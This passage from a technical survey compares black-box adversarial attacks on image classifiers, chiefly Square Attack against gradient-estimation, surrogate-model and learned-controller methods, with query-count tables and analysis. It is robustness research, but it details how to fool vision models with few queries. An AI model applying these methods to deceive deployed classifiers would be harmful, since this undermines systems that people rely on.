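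Even when every value has its own sign, squares beat scattered pixels, cutting the average number of queries from 401 to 153. The overlap argument can't explain this, because with independent signs the average overlap depends on how steep the slopes are at the changed pixels, not on whether they are neighbours. Filter counting offers a reason, since neighbouring pixels act on the same filters together. Meunier and colleagues' finding that random tiles alone often fool convolutional networks also fits this explanation.

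Rectangles needed 93 queries and squares 73, but this is a poor test of the counting argument. The two sides of each rectangle came from independent exponential distributions, scaled so that the average area matched the square's. About half of such rectangles are more than three times as long as they are wide, and about half cover less than 40% of the square's area. The extra 20 queries could come from the elongated shapes, the uneven sizes or both.

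The starting pattern matters most for easy images. With single-sign squares, starting from vertical stripes instead of random signs cut the median number of queries from 26 to 11, but the average only from 91 to 73. With scattered pixels and independent signs, the same change cut the median from 132 to 48 but hardly changed the average.

### Squares in another search method

Because the ablation always uses random search, it can't show whether squares would help a different kind of attack. Roith and colleagues provide a test of this. Their method, consensus-based optimisation, keeps several candidate perturbations, pulls them towards a weighted average in which the better ones count for more, and adds random noise to each. They ran it with noise in a coarse, low-resolution perturbation and with noise made of random squares, again with an epsilon of 0.05:

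| Attack | Inception v3 | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus, low-resolution noise | 417 | 250 | 140 |
| Consensus, square noise | 227 | 96 | 40 |
| Square Attack | 197 | 73 | 31 |

These are average query counts over successful attacks, and no failure rate exceeded 1.5%. Squares brought most of the improvement, but plain random search still did better. The comparison doesn't entirely isolate the effect of squares, because Roith and colleagues also reduced the number of candidates from 50 to 10 and changed another setting for the square version.

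They also tried describing the perturbation as 50 squares and adjusting each square's position and side length. This failed on 9.5% of images on ResNet-50. The advantage seems to come from repeatedly adding new squares rather than from building the perturbation out of a fixed number of them.

### Networks with dilated filters

If squares work because of how filters read an image, a network with unusual filters might resist them. A dilated filter leaves gaps between the pixels it reads, so that nine weights can span 5 by 5 pixels or more. Andriushchenko and colleagues attacked three such networks with an epsilon of 0.05:

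| Network | Failure rate | Average queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRN-A-50 | 0.0% | 86 | 12 |
| DRN-C-42 | 0.0% | 57 | 7 |
| DRN-D-38 | 0.0% | 48 | 6 |

These figures are close to the 73 queries for ResNet-50 and the 31 for VGG-16, so dilation gives no protection. The experiment is a weaker test of the explanation, because these networks dilate only filters in their later layers and the counting argument is about the first layer. Dilation in the first layer wouldn't weaken the case for squares either, since a filter that spans 5 by 5 pixels fits into a 6 by 6 square in four positions and into a 4 by 9 rectangle in none. The experiment also didn't include scattered pixels or rectangles on the same networks, so it shows that the attack still works but not that its squares are the reason. A network without convolutions, such as a transformer, is a harder test.

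## Query counts against gradient-estimation attacks

Dropping the gradient estimate is useful only if the attack then needs fewer queries or fools more images. Andriushchenko and colleagues tested this on 1,000 ImageNet images and three undefended networks (Inception v3, ResNet-50 and VGG-16). Each attack could make up to 10,000 queries per image and perturb the image by at most 0.05 in L-infinity norm or 5 in L2 norm. They ran Bandits, SignHunter and SimBA-DCT with the published code and recommended settings. For the parsimonious attack and for Meunier and colleagues' evolution strategies, they copied the results from the original papers.

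### Results for any wrong label

Each cell gives the failure rate, then the average and median number of queries per success under the L-infinity limit:

| Attack | Inception v3 | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandits | 3.4% / 957 / 218 | 1.4% / 727 / 136 | 2.0% / 394 / 36 |
| Parsimonious | 1.5% / 722 / 237 | – | – |
| CMA-ES on tiles | 0.8% / 630 / 259 | 0.0% / 270 / 143 | 0.1% / 219 / 107 |
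| Diagonal CMA-ES, corners only | 2.3% / 424 / 20 | 1.2% / 417 / 20 | 0.5% / 211 / 2 |
| SignHunter | 1.0% / 471 / 95 | 0.1% / 129 / 39 | 0.3% / 95 / 43 |
| Square Attack | 0.3% / 197 / 24 | 0.0% / 73 / 11 | 0.0% / 31 / 1 |

On ResNet-50, Square Attack averaged 73 queries, SignHunter 129 and Bandits 727. Square Attack came second only once, on the median for Inception v3, where diagonal CMA-ES needed 20 queries but failed on far more images. Square Attack's median of 1 query on VGG-16 means its initial striped perturbation alone fooled the network on at least half of the images.

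Bandits is the only attack in the table that clearly estimates a gradient and steps along it. The rest of the table mostly compares attacks that don't estimate gradients, so the case against estimation also depends on the later reruns with NES.

Square Attack also led when very few queries were allowed. Within 200 queries, its success rate on every network was about 20 percentage points higher than that of an attack based on Bayesian optimisation, which chooses each query using a statistical model fitted to earlier scores. Between 100 and 1,000 queries on Inception v3, Square Attack led all its rivals by more than 10 points. The figures for the Bayesian attack came from its inventors and were based on a different sample of images, but the difference in samples is unlikely to explain a 20-point gap.

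All these counts depend heavily on epsilon. An epsilon of 0.05 allows changes of almost 13 brightness levels, which people can see. At 4/255, where the changes are hard to see, Square Attack's average on ResNet-50 rose from 73 to 652 queries, and its failure rate on Inception v3 rose from 0.3% to 5.4%. Andriushchenko and colleagues didn't run the other attacks at this smaller epsilon.

### How the L2 ranking changes

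The L2 results seem to tell a different story:

| Attack | Inception v3 | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandits | 9.8% / 1,486 / 660 | 6.8% / 939 / 392 | 10.2% / 511 / 196 |
| SimBA-DCT | 35.5% / 651 / 564 | 12.7% / 582 / 467 | 7.9% / 452 / 360 |
| Square Attack | 7.1% / 1,100 / 385 | 0.7% / 616 / 170 | 0.8% / 377 / 109 |

SimBA-DCT has the lowest average on Inception v3 and ResNet-50. But these averages cover successes only, and SimBA-DCT failed on more than a third of the Inception v3 images. Square Attack fooled most of those images too, at a high cost that raises its average. Andriushchenko and colleagues therefore recalculated the averages for the images that all three attacks could fool:

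| Attack and images | Inception v3 | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimBA-DCT, all its successes | 651 | 582 | 452 |
| Square Attack, all its successes | 1,100 | 616 | 377 |
| SimBA-DCT, common successes | 647 | 563 | 421 |
| Square Attack, common successes | 352 | 287 | 217 |

On the common images, Square Attack needed about half as many queries as SimBA-DCT. It also needed fewer than Bandits, by a factor of at least 1.5 on the average and 2 on the median. If the common images on Inception v3 include nearly all of SimBA-DCT's successes, Square Attack must have averaged about 2,800 queries on the other images it successfully attacked there.

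This correction limits the comparison to the common images, which are the easy ones. Another option is to count every failure as the full 10,000 queries. The averages on Inception v3 then become about 1,730 for Square Attack, 2,320 for Bandits and 3,970 for SimBA-DCT, which drops from first place to last. These averages depend on the query limit, since a limit of 20,000 would make each failure count twice as much. Readers who have both the failure rate and the average can at least tell the direction of the bias.

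### Results for a chosen wrong label

The targeted tests used only Inception v3, with up to 100,000 queries under the L-infinity limit and 60,000 under the L2 limit:

| Limit | Attack | Failure rate | Average queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | Bandits | 7.5% | 25,341 | 18,053 |
| | SignHunter | 1.1% | 8,814 | 5,481 |
| | Parsimonious | 0.0% | 7,184 | 5,116 |
| | CMA-ES on tiles | 0.0% | 6,662 | 4,692 |
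| | Square Attack | 0.0% | 4,584 | 2,859 |
| L2 | Bandits | 24.5% | 20,489 | 17,122 |
| | SimBA-DCT | 25.5% | 30,576 | 30,180 |
| | Square Attack | 33.5% | 19,794 | 15,946 |

Square Attack clearly performed best under the L-infinity limit, although SignHunter's row covers only 100 images. Under the L2 limit, Square Attack failed most often. Its slightly lower average query count there doesn't make up for this, because the average leaves out more of the hard images.

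Tuning helps to explain SimBA-DCT's good result. Andriushchenko and colleagues searched for a suitable step size and chose 0.03, which allows about 27,800 accepted steps within an L2 limit of 5, compared with 625 at the usual step of 0.2. However, they left Bandits at its settings for untargeted attacks, and it still failed less often than Square Attack, possibly because every L2 proposal in Square Attack erases a whole window. This may do more harm in a targeted attack, which has to build up evidence for one particular class, but no experiment has tested that explanation.

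### Norm limits, a bug and tuning

SimBA was not built to work within a norm limit, so imposing one puts it at a disadvantage, but running it without one can be just as misleading. Roith and colleagues ran NES on low-frequency waves with an L2 limit of 3, and it fooled Inception v3 on 68.7% of images. SimBA-DCT, run without a limit, fooled it on 86.9%, but with an average norm of 4.6. They treat this as a better result for SimBA-DCT, but a perturbation with a norm of 4.6 would have counted as a failure for NES.

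The rerun also fell short of SimBA-DCT's published success rate of 97.8%. Roith and colleagues suspect this is because they attacked different images. A likelier reason is that Guo and colleagues measured that rate on ResNet-50, while the rerun used Inception v3.

A preprocessing bug distorted the published results for Bandits. The three networks take standardised images, whose pixel values have been shifted and rescaled in the same way as the training images. The Bandits code skipped this step when it selected correctly classified images to attack. It therefore selected images that the networks classified correctly even without standardisation, and these may well be harder to fool than average. After Andriushchenko and colleagues fixed the bug, Bandits' L-infinity failure rate on VGG-16 fell from the published 8.4% to 2.0%. Its L2 failure rate fell from 15.5% to 9.8% on Inception v3 and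 from 17.2% to 10.2% on VGG-16.

Papers can keep repeating old figures for years. Roith and colleagues' large comparison table, from September 2026, still lists the original Bandits results. It also gives ZOO an average of 16,800 queries under a stated limit of 10,000, which is impossible if the averaged runs obeyed the limit.

Settings can matter even more than bugs. Four groups ran NES on Inception v3 with an epsilon of 0.05 and at most 10,000 queries:

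| Who ran NES | Failure rate | Average queries |
|---|---|---|
| Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly | 26% | 1,536 |
| Moon and colleagues | 19.7% | 1,660 |
| Wang | 13.2% | 1,763 |
| Roith and colleagues, at low resolution | 1.6% | 1,388 |

Roith and colleagues searched for a coarse perturbation and enlarged it to the size of the image. They also rescaled the estimated gradient by its L2 norm instead of keeping only its signs, which worked better in all their experiments. These changes lowered NES's failure rate to near that of the attacks without gradient estimation but barely changed its average number of queries. Poor tuning may therefore explain many of NES's failures in older papers, but not its high query counts.

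The choice of loss can also bias a comparison. According to Tariolle and Yger, Square Attack's margin loss guides it towards the nearest competing class, and replacing that loss with cross-entropy removes this guidance. They suggest that Bandits is guided similarly by its assumption that neighbouring pixels have similar gradients. Using cross-entropy for every untargeted attack to make the comparison fair would therefore weaken Square Attack.

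A few hard images dominate the average query counts. Krone and colleagues compared Square Attack with RIBA, their attack that trains a small network during each run to suggest perturbations. On Inception v3, the 5% of images that were hardest for Square Attack took 2,779 queries on average. They account for nearly two thirds of all the queries in its successful runs, and without them its average would fall from 221 to about 86. On the transformer ViT-B/16, Square Attack has the lower average (204 queries against 311), but RIBA has the lower median (79 against 102). Which statistic is more useful depends on whether an attacker has one important image or thousands of interchangeable ones.

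### Reruns and benchmarks

Square Attack's own figures have held up well. On Inception v3, Andriushchenko and colleagues reported an average of 197 queries, Wang 217 and Krone and colleagues 221. Wang's rerun also included three gradient estimators, with these results on ResNet-50:

| Attack | Failure rate | Average queries |
|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | 0.0% | 78 |
| Bandits | 3.4% | 854 |
| ZO-SignSGD | 7.8% | 887 |
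| NES | 8.7% | 1,335 |

The gap is more than tenfold in each case. Wang's failure rates for Bandits are somewhat suspect, though. For Inception v3, ResNet-50 and VGG-16 they are 8.4%, 3.4% and 4.6%, the same figures as in the Bandits paper but with the first and last swapped. The query counts differ from the paper's, so at least those seem to be new measurements.

*BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023) is the broadest benchmark. It puts 29 attacks that query the target and 30 that rely on transfer from other models into one codebase, and tests them on several networks with CIFAR-10 and part of ImageNet, in 14,950 evaluations. The shared codebase removes some of the preprocessing differences that distorted earlier comparisons. The results alone still don't show why one attack beats another, because complete attacks differ in their loss, starting point and shape of perturbation as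 well as their search method. Zarzecki and Arabas (2026), in *Large-scale Testing Global Optimization Methods with Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, still describe the effect of the optimisation method on score-based attacks as under-explored.

### Why skipping the estimate can win

Random search can move after every query, while a gradient estimator makes many queries before each move. This difference alone can't explain why random search needs fewer queries, because the estimator would do slightly better on a perfectly linear loss.

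Suppose an attacker spends *n* queries on random directions of equal length in *d* dimensions, with *n* much smaller than *d*. Random search adds up the directions that lower the loss, about half of them. NES tests *n*/2 directions with two queries each and weights them by the difference in loss. The cosine similarity between the resulting perturbation and the best direction is roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{n}{\pi d}} \text{ for random search}, \qquad \sqrt{\frac{n}{2d}} \text{ for NES}$$

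With 1,000 queries and a perturbation made of 50 by 50 tiles in three colours, the figure is 0.21 for random search and 0.26 for gradient estimation. Random search does worse because it doesn't distinguish directions that help a little from those that help a lot, and it makes no use of the results from directions that hurt. Its practical advantage must therefore come from factors outside the linear model.

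NES and Square Attack differ in the size of the changes they test. In Roith and colleagues' experiments, each NES step queried 50 copies of the current image with slight noise added, then used one more query to check whether the updated image fooled the classifier. The noise had a standard deviation of only 0.001, so the 50 copies had almost no chance of fooling the classifier. The median attack on ResNet-50 took 715 queries, which covers an initial check and 14 steps. In Square Attack, every query tests an image that uses nearly all of the allowed perturbation and could end the attack.

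Trying large changes seems to matter more than moving after every query. Like NES, CMA-ES queries a whole batch before it moves, but it tries large changes, and it averaged 270 queries on ResNet-50. The consensus method averaged 250. Roith and colleagues used the same margin loss for NES and the consensus method, so the loss can't explain the gap between their query counts.

Starting with the full allowed perturbation helps most when almost any large change will succeed. Roith and colleagues illustrate this with a small classifier with two inputs. In the untargeted attack, one of the consensus method's starting points was already adversarial, while NES started at the original point and had to move to the boundary. In the targeted attack, only a tiny region near the edge of the permitted ball would work, and NES found it but the consensus method did not.

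Square Attack's advantage over NES on ImageNet is smaller when the attack must produce a chosen label. On Inception v3 under the L-infinity limit, NES needed about seven times as many queries as Square Attack to produce any wrong label (1,388 against 197), but only 2.2 times as many to produce a chosen one (10,164 against 4,584). The figures come from different papers and samples of images, but the drop in the ratio is large. Square Attack's random start seldom lands on one particular class out of 1,000, so most of its head start disappears.

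The shape of the changes matters as well, and here the comparison has to be fair to the estimators, which can also use the structure of images. These are average query counts on ResNet-50 with an epsilon of 0.05. All the failure rates are below 1.5%:

| Search method | Form of the changes | Average queries |
|---|---|---|
| NES | Low-resolution perturbation | 1,044 |
| Bandits | Tiles, plus knowledge of earlier gradients | 727 |
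| CMA-ES | Tiles | 270 |
| Consensus | Low-resolution perturbation | 250 |
| (1+1) evolution strategy | Tiles | 218 |
| Square Attack | Squares at any position | 73 |

With similarly coarse perturbations, methods that try large changes need roughly a third to a fifth as many queries as gradient estimators. Placing squares freely cuts the number by another factor of three. The ablation supports the conclusion that both the large changes and the squares contribute, since random search with scattered pixels and independent signs needed 401 queries, still fewer than Bandits with its tiles. Each part's share of the reduction is approximate because the rows come from several papers with different settings.

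Using squares doesn't necessarily improve a gradient estimator. When Roith and colleagues described the perturbation by the positions and sizes of 50 squares, NES failed on 17.2% of ResNet-50 images and averaged 2,700 queries on the rest. The small noise NES adds would typically shift a square by about a fifth of a pixel, so most edges don't move and the scores provide little information. They used random squares as noise only in the consensus method and didn't try estimating a gradient from them. That experiment would more cleanly separate the effect of using squares from the effect of avoiding gradient estimation.

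A better estimator can also narrow the gap. ZO-NGD corrects the estimated gradient for how sensitive the classifier's output probabilities are. According to Roith and colleagues' table, it averaged 582 queries on Inception v3 with a 3.0% failure rate, well below Bandits' 957 queries but about three times Square Attack's 197.

Square Attack is easy to tune. It succeeded on every ResNet-50 image with initial squares covering anything from 1.25% to 40% of the pixels, and always averaged fewer than 140 queries, so a poor choice of initial size does little harm. But ease of tuning doesn't explain the ranking, because SignHunter has no settings to tune once its step equals epsilon, and it still needed more queries than Square Attack on every network.

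### Where estimation does better

Square Attack's advantages depend on searching among pixels. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model*, moved six attacks into the latent space of the image generator Stable Diffusion, the compressed representation from which it produces a picture. The attacker changes this representation at six points while the generator reconstructs the original image, with 60 or 120 queries at each point. There is no limit on the change to individual pixels. On 1,000 images and eleven networks, including transformers, the average accuracy after each attack was:

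| Attack | Up to 360 queries per image | Up to 720 queries per image |
|---|---|---|
| ZO-SignSGD | 21.3% | 12.1% |
| SignHunter | 22.5% | 14.3% |
| NES | 24.2% | 12.6% |
| Bandits | 26.6% | 16.7% |
| Square Attack | 37.7% | 24.1% |
| SimBA | 79.6% | 70.8% |

Lower is better for the attacker, so the usual order is almost reversed. Chen and colleagues attribute this to how much each query changes. NES, ZO-SignSGD and SignHunter alter every number in the representation at once, while Square Attack changes one window and SimBA one number. SignHunter's good result supports this explanation, because it keeps or rejects sign flips much as random search does. The experiment is therefore better evidence that broad changes help under a tight query budget than that gradient estimation does. There is also much less reason to use Square Attack's stripes and squares here, since the classifier's first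 filters process the decoded picture and not the latent numbers.

Gradient estimation can also work better when the perturbation should be as small as possible. *Power Homotopy for Zeroth-Order Non-Convex Optimizations* (2025) compares Square Attack with GS-PowerHP, which estimates the gradient of a smoothed version of its objective. On 100 images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10, both methods always succeeded, but GS-PowerHP's perturbations were much smaller. On 100 ImageNet images, its perturbations were again smaller, but it sometimes failed, while Square Attack always succeeded. Square Attack uses the full perturbation size that epsilon allows by design and stops at the first success, so it was bound to compare poorly on perturbation size. An attacker who wants smaller changes would have to lower epsilon and use more queries.

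### Attacks that borrow another model

Using substitute models reduces query counts the most. *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (2022) describes an attacker who has several such models and makes an image that fools a weighted combination of them. The attacker then queries the target and uses its score to adjust the weights. With ten substitutes, targeted attacks on DenseNet-121 succeeded on 98% of images, and another experiment reached 96% within 50 queries. Square Attack's targeted attacks on Inception v3 averaged 4,584 queries. The networks differ, but the gap is large enough to leave little doubt that a good set of substitutes saves thousands of queries.

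A substitute model can also supply directions for a search that doesn't estimate gradients. GFCS, by Lord and colleagues, does this with a search much like SimBA's. The attacker first tries the substitute's gradient as a direction and, if that doesn't help, samples other directions that change the substitute's class scores. As in SimBA, the attacker uses the target's scores only to decide which steps to keep, so the reduction in queries comes entirely from proposing better directions.

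Comparing these attacks with Square Attack is fair only if the attacker has the same resources in both cases. In *SoK*, Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) added substitute models to an attack that an earlier paper had beaten, and overturned that paper's claim to be the state of the art. Andriushchenko and colleagues left attacks that use substitute models out of their comparison and pointed out that query counts don't include the effort of training a substitute, which is high for ImageNet. That effort is small for an attacker who can download a suitable network, but it may be decisive if the target has unusual classes or private training data.

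## Learned proposals and networks without convolutions

Square Attack needs no substitute model, but it depends on hand-chosen settings. Andriushchenko and colleagues fixed the size schedule in advance and gave all eight colours (the combinations of plus and minus for red, green and blue) the same probability. The schedule suits some query limits better than others, and the best starting size depends on the images. The suggested first square covers 30% of the pixels on CIFAR-10, compared with 5% in untargeted attacks on ImageNet. Zheng and colleagues used 5% for every dataset, norm and goal in BlackboxBench. This makes the first square on a CIFAR-10 image 7 pixels wide instead of 18, so their benchmark may understate the attack's performance on that dataset.

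### Controllers for size and colour

Yatsura and colleagues replaced both hand-made choices with small neural networks, which they call controllers. Their Meta Square Attack keeps the stripes, the random positions and the rule for accepting a square.

Before each proposal, the size controller receives two numbers. The first is a clock, $\log_2(t/5000 + 1)$, which rises from 0 to 1 over 5,000 queries. The second measures how often recent proposals have succeeded:

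$$R_t = \gamma R_{t-1} + (1-\gamma)\frac{r_t}{0.25}$$

Here $r_t$ is 1 if the latest proposal improved the loss and 0 if it didn't, and $\gamma$ sets how slowly old results fade. If one proposal in four succeeds, $R$ settles around 1. If one in twenty does, it settles around 0.2. The controller turns the two inputs into a number $s'$, which gives the side length

$$s = 1 + (s_{\max} - 1)\,\frac{1}{1 + e^{-s'}}$$

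rounded to a whole pixel, where $s_{\max}$ is the largest side allowed. An $s'$ of 0 gives a square about half the maximum width.

The colour controller works in a similar way. It computes a score for each colour from the clock and that colour's recent success rate, and samples colours with higher scores more often. Every colour keeps a minimum probability, so none drops out after a run of bad luck.

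Each controller has two hidden layers of ten units, or about 150 parameters, so running it takes almost no computation compared with a query. The original schedule requires the attacker to know the query limit in advance, but the controllers apparently don't, because their clock always runs to 5,000.

### Training on one white-box model

Yatsura and colleagues trained both controllers on a single ResNet-18 that had been adversarially trained on CIFAR-10. They ran the attack on 1,000 images for 1,000 queries each and used the model's gradients to adjust the controllers so that the proposals improved the loss more.

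A side length in whole pixels has no useful derivative, and neither does a random choice among eight colours. Training therefore uses a continuous side length and a smooth approximation of the colour choice. It also optimises each proposal only for its immediate effect on the loss, because gradients traced back through a thousand steps would be far too noisy. As a result, the controllers can't learn to accept a smaller gain now for a larger one later.

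Ten passes over the images take ten million evaluations of the attacker's own model. The attacker does this only once, and afterwards the controllers use only the target's scores.

### Gains at different query limits

Yatsura and colleagues then attacked the 16 robust CIFAR-10 networks on which they had compared the original schedule with AutoAttack's. The controllers had never seen these networks. The table shows how many percentage points further Meta Square Attack lowered robust accuracy than the better of the two hand-made schedules:

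| Query limit | Average gain | Smallest gain | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 4.3 | 3.1 | 5.6 |
| 1,000 | 3.9 | 2.7 | 5.4 |
| 2,500 | 1.6 | 0.9 | 2.1 |
| 5,000 | 0.4 | −0.1 | 1.0 |

On one of these networks, the learned version reduced accuracy to 63.9% with 500 queries, while the original schedule needed 1,000 queries to reach 63.5%. Learning can therefore roughly halve the number of queries needed for a short attack, but it makes little difference at 5,000 queries.

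The controllers also transferred to other datasets, since neither of their inputs depends on the image size or the number of classes. On two robust CIFAR-100 networks, the gains were 3.5 and 4.9 points at 500 queries and less than half a point at 5,000. On two robust ImageNet networks, they were between 1.2 and 2.3 points at every query limit. These gains aren't much larger than the uncertainty of about one point in each figure, though all eight comparisons showed an improvement.

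The largest gains came in targeted attacks on undefended ImageNet networks. After 5,000 queries on ResNet-50, the original attack had failed on 34.4% of all test images, compared with 12.1% for the learned one. This comparison included only the original schedule, so a better hand-made schedule might have closed part of the gap. In untargeted attacks on Inception v3, the learned version failed on fewer images at 500 queries (10.2% against 16.6%) but on slightly more at 2,500 and 5,000.

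For L2 limits, Yatsura and colleagues trained a separate size controller and reported a gain of about 3 points over the original schedule. The gain over AutoAttack's schedule was between 0.4 and 1.9 points on the two networks they show in detail.

### What the controllers learned

Like the hand-designed squares, the learned squares shrink over time, but more slowly when many proposals succeed. This makes sense, because there is little reason to make fine corrections while large squares still help.

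In attacks on one robust network, the colour controller drew black and white (all three signs minus, or all three plus) about 18% of the time each, compared with 12.5% under uniform sampling. This is mildly surprising because forcing all three channels to share a sign had made Square Attack much slower on an undefended ResNet-50. The best colours may differ between networks, which would be a reason to adapt them during the attack.

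An ablation on another CIFAR-10 network separates the two controllers. The figures are robust accuracies:

| Size | Colour | 500 queries | 2,500 queries | 5,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original schedule | Equal chances | 80.6% | 70.8% | 67.5% |
| Original schedule | Learned | 81.0% | 69.9% | 67.2% |
| Learned | Equal chances | 76.9% | 69.8% | 67.6% |
| Learned | Learned | 76.9% | 69.0% | 67.2% |

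The whole gain at 500 queries comes from the sizes, while the small gain that remains at 5,000 queries comes from the colours, probably because the colour controller needs many results before it can select good colours. All versions still sample positions uniformly at random, and Yatsura and colleagues suggest learning those next.

### Consensus instead of a single current image

Meta Square Attack changes how the attacker draws the next square but still follows one current image. In consensus-based optimisation, the method of Roith and colleagues, the attacker follows several candidates $x_n$ with losses $f(x_n)$. In each round, the attacker computes their weighted average, the consensus point $c$, and updates every candidate:

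$$c = \frac{\sum_n x_n e^{-\alpha f(x_n)}}{\sum_n e^{-\alpha f(x_n)}}, \qquad x_n \leftarrow x_n - \tau(x_n - c) + \text{noise}$$

A larger $\alpha$ gives the candidates with low losses more weight, and $\tau$ sets how far each candidate moves.

Roith and colleagues have two versions that use squares. In the weaker one, the attacker moves and resizes a fixed set of 50 squares but can't change their colours or the striped background. In the better one, each candidate is a whole image, and the noise is a new random square whose size follows Square Attack's schedule.

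Even the better version did not improve on Square Attack, and on ResNet-50 it needed about a third more queries. Each round uses ten queries, one per candidate. In targeted attacks on Inception v3 with a low-resolution perturbation, the consensus method averaged 14,478 queries, more than three times as many as Square Attack, and failed on 3.5% of images.

Averaging is a likely reason. Suppose two candidates have losses of 0.20 and 0.30, and one raises a pixel by epsilon while the other lowers it by the same amount. With $\alpha$ at 10, the consensus raises the pixel by only 0.46 epsilon. With $\alpha$ at 50, it raises the pixel by 0.99 epsilon, but the consensus is then nearly identical to the better candidate. Roith and colleagues also saw in their images that low values of $\alpha$ made the squares fainter and the loss worse. The candidates still help each other somewhat, since switching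 off the pull towards the consensus increased the number of queries in a test on 50 images.

### An actor and a critic for each image

RIBA, the reinforcement-learning-inspired attack of Krone and colleagues, does use the results of failed proposals. The attacker stores every perturbation it tries together with its reward, which is the logarithm of the highest probability among the wrong classes minus the logarithm of the correct class's probability. A small network, the critic, learns from these records to predict the reward of an untried perturbation.

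The actor consists of a mean and a standard deviation for each value in the perturbation. To make a proposal, the attacker samples each value from the distribution these define and applies tanh to keep the change within the L-infinity limit, as Meunier and colleagues did. After each query, the attacker updates the critic 40 times and the actor 120 times. The actor's updates favour perturbations for which the critic predicts a high reward, while keeping some randomness. They need no further queries because the critic stands in for the target.

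On CIFAR-10, with a limit of 8/255, both attacks succeeded on all 9,498 test images that a ResNet-18 classified correctly. RIBA averaged 107 queries, 27% fewer than Square Attack's 147, and the medians were 50 and 67. However, Krone and colleagues had tuned RIBA on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, while Square Attack ran with its suggested settings. On Inception v3, RIBA needed slightly more queries than Square Attack on average (239 against 221) and about twice as many at the median (66 against 31). But RIBA averaged 2,069 queries on the 5% of images it found hardest, while Square Attack averaged 2,779 on its own hardest 5%.

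RIBA requires far more computation than Square Attack, whose own arithmetic is negligible. With 107 queries, the attacker makes about 17,000 updates for a single CIFAR-10 image. By a rough count, the updates after each query take 3 to 4 billion multiplications, about as many as one pass of an ImageNet picture through ResNet-50. RIBA is therefore most useful when queries are limited and the attacker has plenty of computer time.

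RIBA is also sensitive to how the attacker measures the reward. Without the logarithms, its average query count rose from 107 to 579. Random search is less sensitive because it only checks whether a score improved, while the critic has to learn by how much.

An attacker can also send RIBA's proposals in batches. Batches of eight cut the average number of calls from 107 to 24, but those 24 calls contain about 192 images, so batching saves time but not money if the service charges per image. NES and CMA-ES also test whole batches before each update, so Krone and colleagues overstate when they call this ability unique to RIBA.

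### Directions from a substitute's gradients

In GFCS (Lord and colleagues), the attacker takes directions from substitute models and tries both signs of each on the target, as in SimBA. The attacker first tries the margin-loss gradients of the available substitutes. If they all fail, the attacker draws a random weight between −1 and 1 for each class and uses the gradient of the weighted sum of a substitute's class scores. For ImageNet, these fallback directions span at most 1,000 dimensions, compared with 268,203 for an Inception v3 image. After any success, the attacker returns to the margin-loss gradients.

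With a ResNet-152 as the only substitute, the results for untargeted attacks were:

| Target | Median queries | Success rate | Success rate without the fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 6 | 99.9% | 58.6% |
| ResNet-50 | 4 | 99.9% | 75.9% |
| Inception v3 | 18 | 98.6% | 38.3% |

The substitute's loss gradient was enough for most images, and the fallback succeeded on many of the others, though usually with far more queries. The L2 limit here was about 12 for VGG-16 and ResNet-50 and 16 for Inception v3. The earlier L2 comparisons used a much stricter limit of 5, so these medians can't be compared with Square Attack's.

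GFCS requires much more knowledge than random search. The attacker needs the target's scores and a substitute network with known weights that recognises the same classes and has learned similar features. Lord and colleagues used only ImageNet networks as substitutes and targets. They say it is controversial whether real attackers have both kinds of access, and they take no side. Meta Square Attack also needs a white-box model, but only for training, and that model can have entirely different classes from the target.

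Lord and colleagues point out that Square Attack also relies on prior knowledge, since its stripes and squares are based on what people had learned about fooling convolutional networks. These patterns might not work on other kinds of network.

### Vision transformers

A vision transformer cuts the image into patches, turns each patch into a list of numbers, then repeatedly combines information across patches. An early comparison, *Adversarial Robustness Comparison of Vision Transformer and MLP-Mixer to CNNs* (2021), found that query-based attacks generally needed more queries and succeeded less often on transformers than on convolutional networks. The same was true of the MLP-Mixer, which processes patches with fully connected layers.

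Krone and colleagues' tests from 2026 are more informative about squares, because they ran three attacks with the same epsilon of 0.05 and the same limit of 10,000 queries on both kinds of network. These are the median query counts:

| Attack | Inception v3 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
| SimBA | 1,021 | 690 |
| Square Attack | 31 | 102 |
| RIBA | 66 | 79 |

Square Attack's median more than tripled on the transformer, while RIBA's rose by a fifth and SimBA's fell. Krone and colleagues attribute Square Attack's increase to its starting pattern of vertical stripes, which Andriushchenko and colleagues chose by testing on convolutional networks. This explanation is plausible, since the stripes matter most for easy images and the median mostly reflects those. But Krone and colleagues didn't try a different starting pattern, so they haven't established it.

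Square perturbations seem to work well against the transformer too. Square Attack fooled it on 99.9% of images, with a slightly lower average query count than on Inception v3. It still needed less than a fifth as many queries on average as SimBA, even though SimBA's average excludes the fifth of the images on which SimBA failed.

The filter-counting argument also applies to a transformer in modified form. ViT-B/16 multiplies each patch of 16 by 16 pixels by the same weights, which is equivalent to a convolution whose filter moves 16 pixels at a time. A 16-pixel square aligned with a patch covers all of it, but the same square shifted by 8 pixels in both directions covers only a quarter of each of four patches. With a limit of 10,000 queries, Square Attack's squares are 13 pixels wide after 1,000 iterations, too small to cover a whole patch.

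Squares aligned with the patch grid might therefore do better than squares placed anywhere. Krone and colleagues didn't test this, and the gain isn't certain. A partly covered patch still changes the network's input, and free placement lets the attacker put edges inside patches, which may harm the classifier just as much.

### Fully connected and Kolmogorov–Arnold networks

A fully connected network has no filters at all. Every unit in its first layer reads the whole image, with a separate weight for each pixel. Alter, Lapid and Sipper (2024), in *On the Robustness of Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*, compared such networks with Kolmogorov–Arnold networks, which learn a curve for each connection instead of a single weight. They matched the two types roughly by number of parameters. On 1,000 MNIST images for each score-based attack, with an epsilon of 32/255, these accuracies remained:

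| Network | Square Attack | SimBA | NES | PGD (white-box) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, small | 2.4% | 0.2% | 2.1% | 0.5% |
| Fully connected, medium | 3.3% | 18.4% | 19.9% | 0.8% |
| Fully connected, large | 2.4% | 5.8% | 5.3% | 4.8% |
| Kolmogorov–Arnold, large | 24.2% | 38.8% | 0.0% | 1.6% |

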